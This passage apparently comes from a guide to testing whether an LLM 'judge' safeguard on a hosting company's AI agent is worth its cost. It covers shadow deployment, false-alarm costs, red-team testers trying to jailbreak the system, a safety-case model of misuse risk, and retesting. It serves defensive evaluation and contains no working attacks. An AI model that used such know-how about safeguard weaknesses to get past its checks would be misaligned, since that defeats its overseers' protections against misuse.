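At the hosting company, the judge catches 33 of the 60 past takeovers, or 55%, with an interval of roughly 42% to 68%. Takeovers cost $20,000 a month, so the judge would save between $8,400 and $13,600 of that.

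### Run the judge in shadow deployment

A month of shadow deployment then shows how often the judge flags real customers and how long it takes when the system is busy. Staff review the flagged cases mixed with unflagged ones. They don't see the judge's verdicts, so that they don't simply agree with them.

Out of 100,000 requests, the judge wrongly flags 330. Of these, 150 come from resellers, who manage websites for many clients and made 10,000 of the requests. Blocking a reseller's request can hold up a whole batch of changes, at a cost of $100. The other 180 false alarms would cost $5 each. Including $200 for running the judge, the total is $16,100 a month, which is more than the judge would save even at the top of the interval.

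Shadow deployment also supplies new attack cases. When a victim reports a takeover, the company can look up whether the judge flagged the change that led to it. But a shadow run can't show what people do after a block. Some customers will rephrase the request and succeed, while others will leave. To measure this, the company can turn the judge on for a random half of its accounts. It should randomise by account, not by request, because otherwise a blocked user could try again and land in the group without the judge.

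### Have independent testers attack the whole system

The 60 past takeovers came from people who faced the old system. To find out how well the new one resists attack, the company needs testers who adapt to it. They should spend the same number of hours attacking the system with the judge as without it. If the same people attack both versions, the company should randomise the order, because they will learn from whichever they attack first.

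*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing testers who don't own shares in the developer, since shareholders would gain from a successful launch. It also recommends paying testers more when they get past the safeguards, and giving them at least the information and resources that a real attacker would have.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues give the example of novices who want a chatbot's help with a large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester then tries to get the chatbot to answer them, and the developer records how many succeed over time. Testers keep working when their accounts would have been banned, but the developer adds the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team estimates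 that delay by trying to open new accounts.

The next step converts this effort into risk. Suppose a person can get *Q* useful answers a day from an unguarded model, and the safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of work to getting *r* answers. Progress that took *r*/*Q* days now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The expected yearly loss is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to try. The developer subtracts the loss expected if the model didn't exist. (The published formula for that case uses the success curve of the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

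In this invented example, there are five attempts a year, each success causes $100 million of damage, and anyone who works for the required time succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | 120 | 6% | $30 million |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40% | $200 million |
| All safeguards except the judge | 50 | 25% | $125 million |
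| All safeguards | 90 | 10% | $50 million |

With all its safeguards on, the model adds $20 million a year to the risk that existed without it, and the developer compares this figure with a limit set in advance. Clymer and colleagues assess all the safeguards together, so the row without the judge is an addition to their method. A developer needs that row to attribute the $75 million difference to the judge, and gets it by repeating the attacks with the judge switched off.

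The testers' hours were measured, but the share of people willing to spend 90 days is a guess. If that share were 20% instead of 10%, the judge's benefit would fall from $75 million to $25 million. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that very cautious assumptions could needlessly burden companies. The method still shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

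Testing continues after release, and testers may use jailbreaks found online or bought. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a jailbreak defeated every safeguard, so responding within a month was quick enough. The method is unsuitable for harm that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests, because the developer couldn't respond in time.

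### Choose one of four outcomes

The decision rule should name the evidence that each outcome requires.

| Outcome | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Keep the judge on all traffic | The low estimate of losses prevented exceeds the high estimate of costs, and most of the benefit survives adaptive attacks |
| Narrow it to some traffic | The judge passes that test on traffic that the operator can reliably identify in advance |
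| Move it to later review | The judge's flags lead staff to real incidents, blocking costs too much, and staff can undo the harm in time |
| Remove it | Even the high estimate of losses prevented is below the cost, on all traffic and on any part of it that the operator could separate |

The hosting company should exempt resellers from the judge. The judge would then cost $1,080 a month and still save at least $8,400. None of the 60 takeovers involved a reseller, so by the 3/*n* rule at most about 5% of takeovers do, and the exemption would miss very few. It should depend on a signed contract, because an attacker could simply claim to be a reseller in the chat. The company chose this exemption after seeing the results, so it should also test it on the next month's traffic before relying on it.

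If takeovers usually did no damage for the first day, the company could let every change through and have staff check the flagged ones the same afternoon. Resellers would not have to wait, and staff could reverse a bad change before anyone used it.

A poor result on a few cases isn't enough to justify removing the judge. If it had caught none of the 60 takeovers, its true catch rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate it would save $1,000 a month, slightly less than even the narrowed judge costs, so the company could remove it with some confidence. If it had caught none of ten, its true catch rate could be as high as 26%, and the company would have to keep testing.

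If the range of possible savings includes both a profit and a loss, the company should find out which input causes the uncertainty. If it is the catch rate, collecting four times as many baseline misses will roughly halve the interval. But if the judge would either save $700 a month or lose $500, a $20,000 round of attacks isn't worth paying for, and the company can choose the simpler system. Where a miss would be irreversible, the company can reasonably keep the judge while testing continues. Because a temporary judge tends to become permanent, the rule should include a deadline and what the company will do if the evidence is still unclear by then.

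A decision rule can also be so lenient that any judge passes it. Yang checked for this when testing whether the rule layer and the judges failed independently. One test required a correlation below 0.30, and all four pairings of the rule layer with a judge met it. But two judges that clearly tended to fail together also met it, and Yang had decided beforehand that this would disqualify the test. An operator can run a similar check with a dummy judge that flags cases at random, at the same rate as the real judge. If the dummy passes, the decision rule needs to be stricter.

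### Separate the duty to have safeguards from evidence that they work

A law, a contract or an insurer may require safeguards regardless of the test result. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce those models' systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

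The code's safety chapter covers much of what a good test needs. Providers that sign it agree to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and describe the safeguards needed at each level of risk. They assess the risk fully before release and run lighter checks at planned points afterwards. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again. They also agree to keep checking that the safeguards work, taking into account the software around the model.

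The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the drafters that they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The chapter covers providers of models, not the systems that other companies build on them, so the hosting company couldn't use it as a reason to keep its judge.

According to the code, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Even compliance would be weak evidence that a particular judge is useful, because a provider could meet its duties through other safeguards while the judge caught nothing new. A company that keeps a judge only because of a legal duty should record that reason and leave the judge out of its estimate of threats stopped. It can also ask whether something else would satisfy the duty, since under the code alternatives deserve consideration if they achieve equal or better safety more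 efficiently.

### Repeat the test when the system changes

Different changes call for repeating different parts of the test:

- **A new main model:** Run the stored threats through the new baseline, because it may miss different ones, and then run the judge on those misses.
- **A new judge version:** Run the old and new versions on the same threats and harmless cases, and compare them with McNemar's test.
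- **New tools or permissions:** Start again by naming the threat, because the agent can now do damage that none of the stored cases cover.
- **New traffic:** Repeat the shadow deployment when the product reaches a new country, language or profession, and add threats from that setting.

A new version of the judge can change one error rate but not the other. When Yang collected new verdicts from DeepSeek, its miss rate was almost the same as in an older set (7.7% and 8.1%), but its false-positive rate had fallen from 8.5% to 3.3%. Small differences in the instructions may have contributed to the drop. A provider may switch versions without notice, as happened in Yang's tests, so the operator should record the model name returned with each call.

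An operator should also repeat the test after a serious incident, and on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. The European code requires providers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a safeguard has become much less effective. Each repeat should include some new threats, because once a team has studied and fixed the old misses, the system will do well on those cases whether or not the judge has improved.
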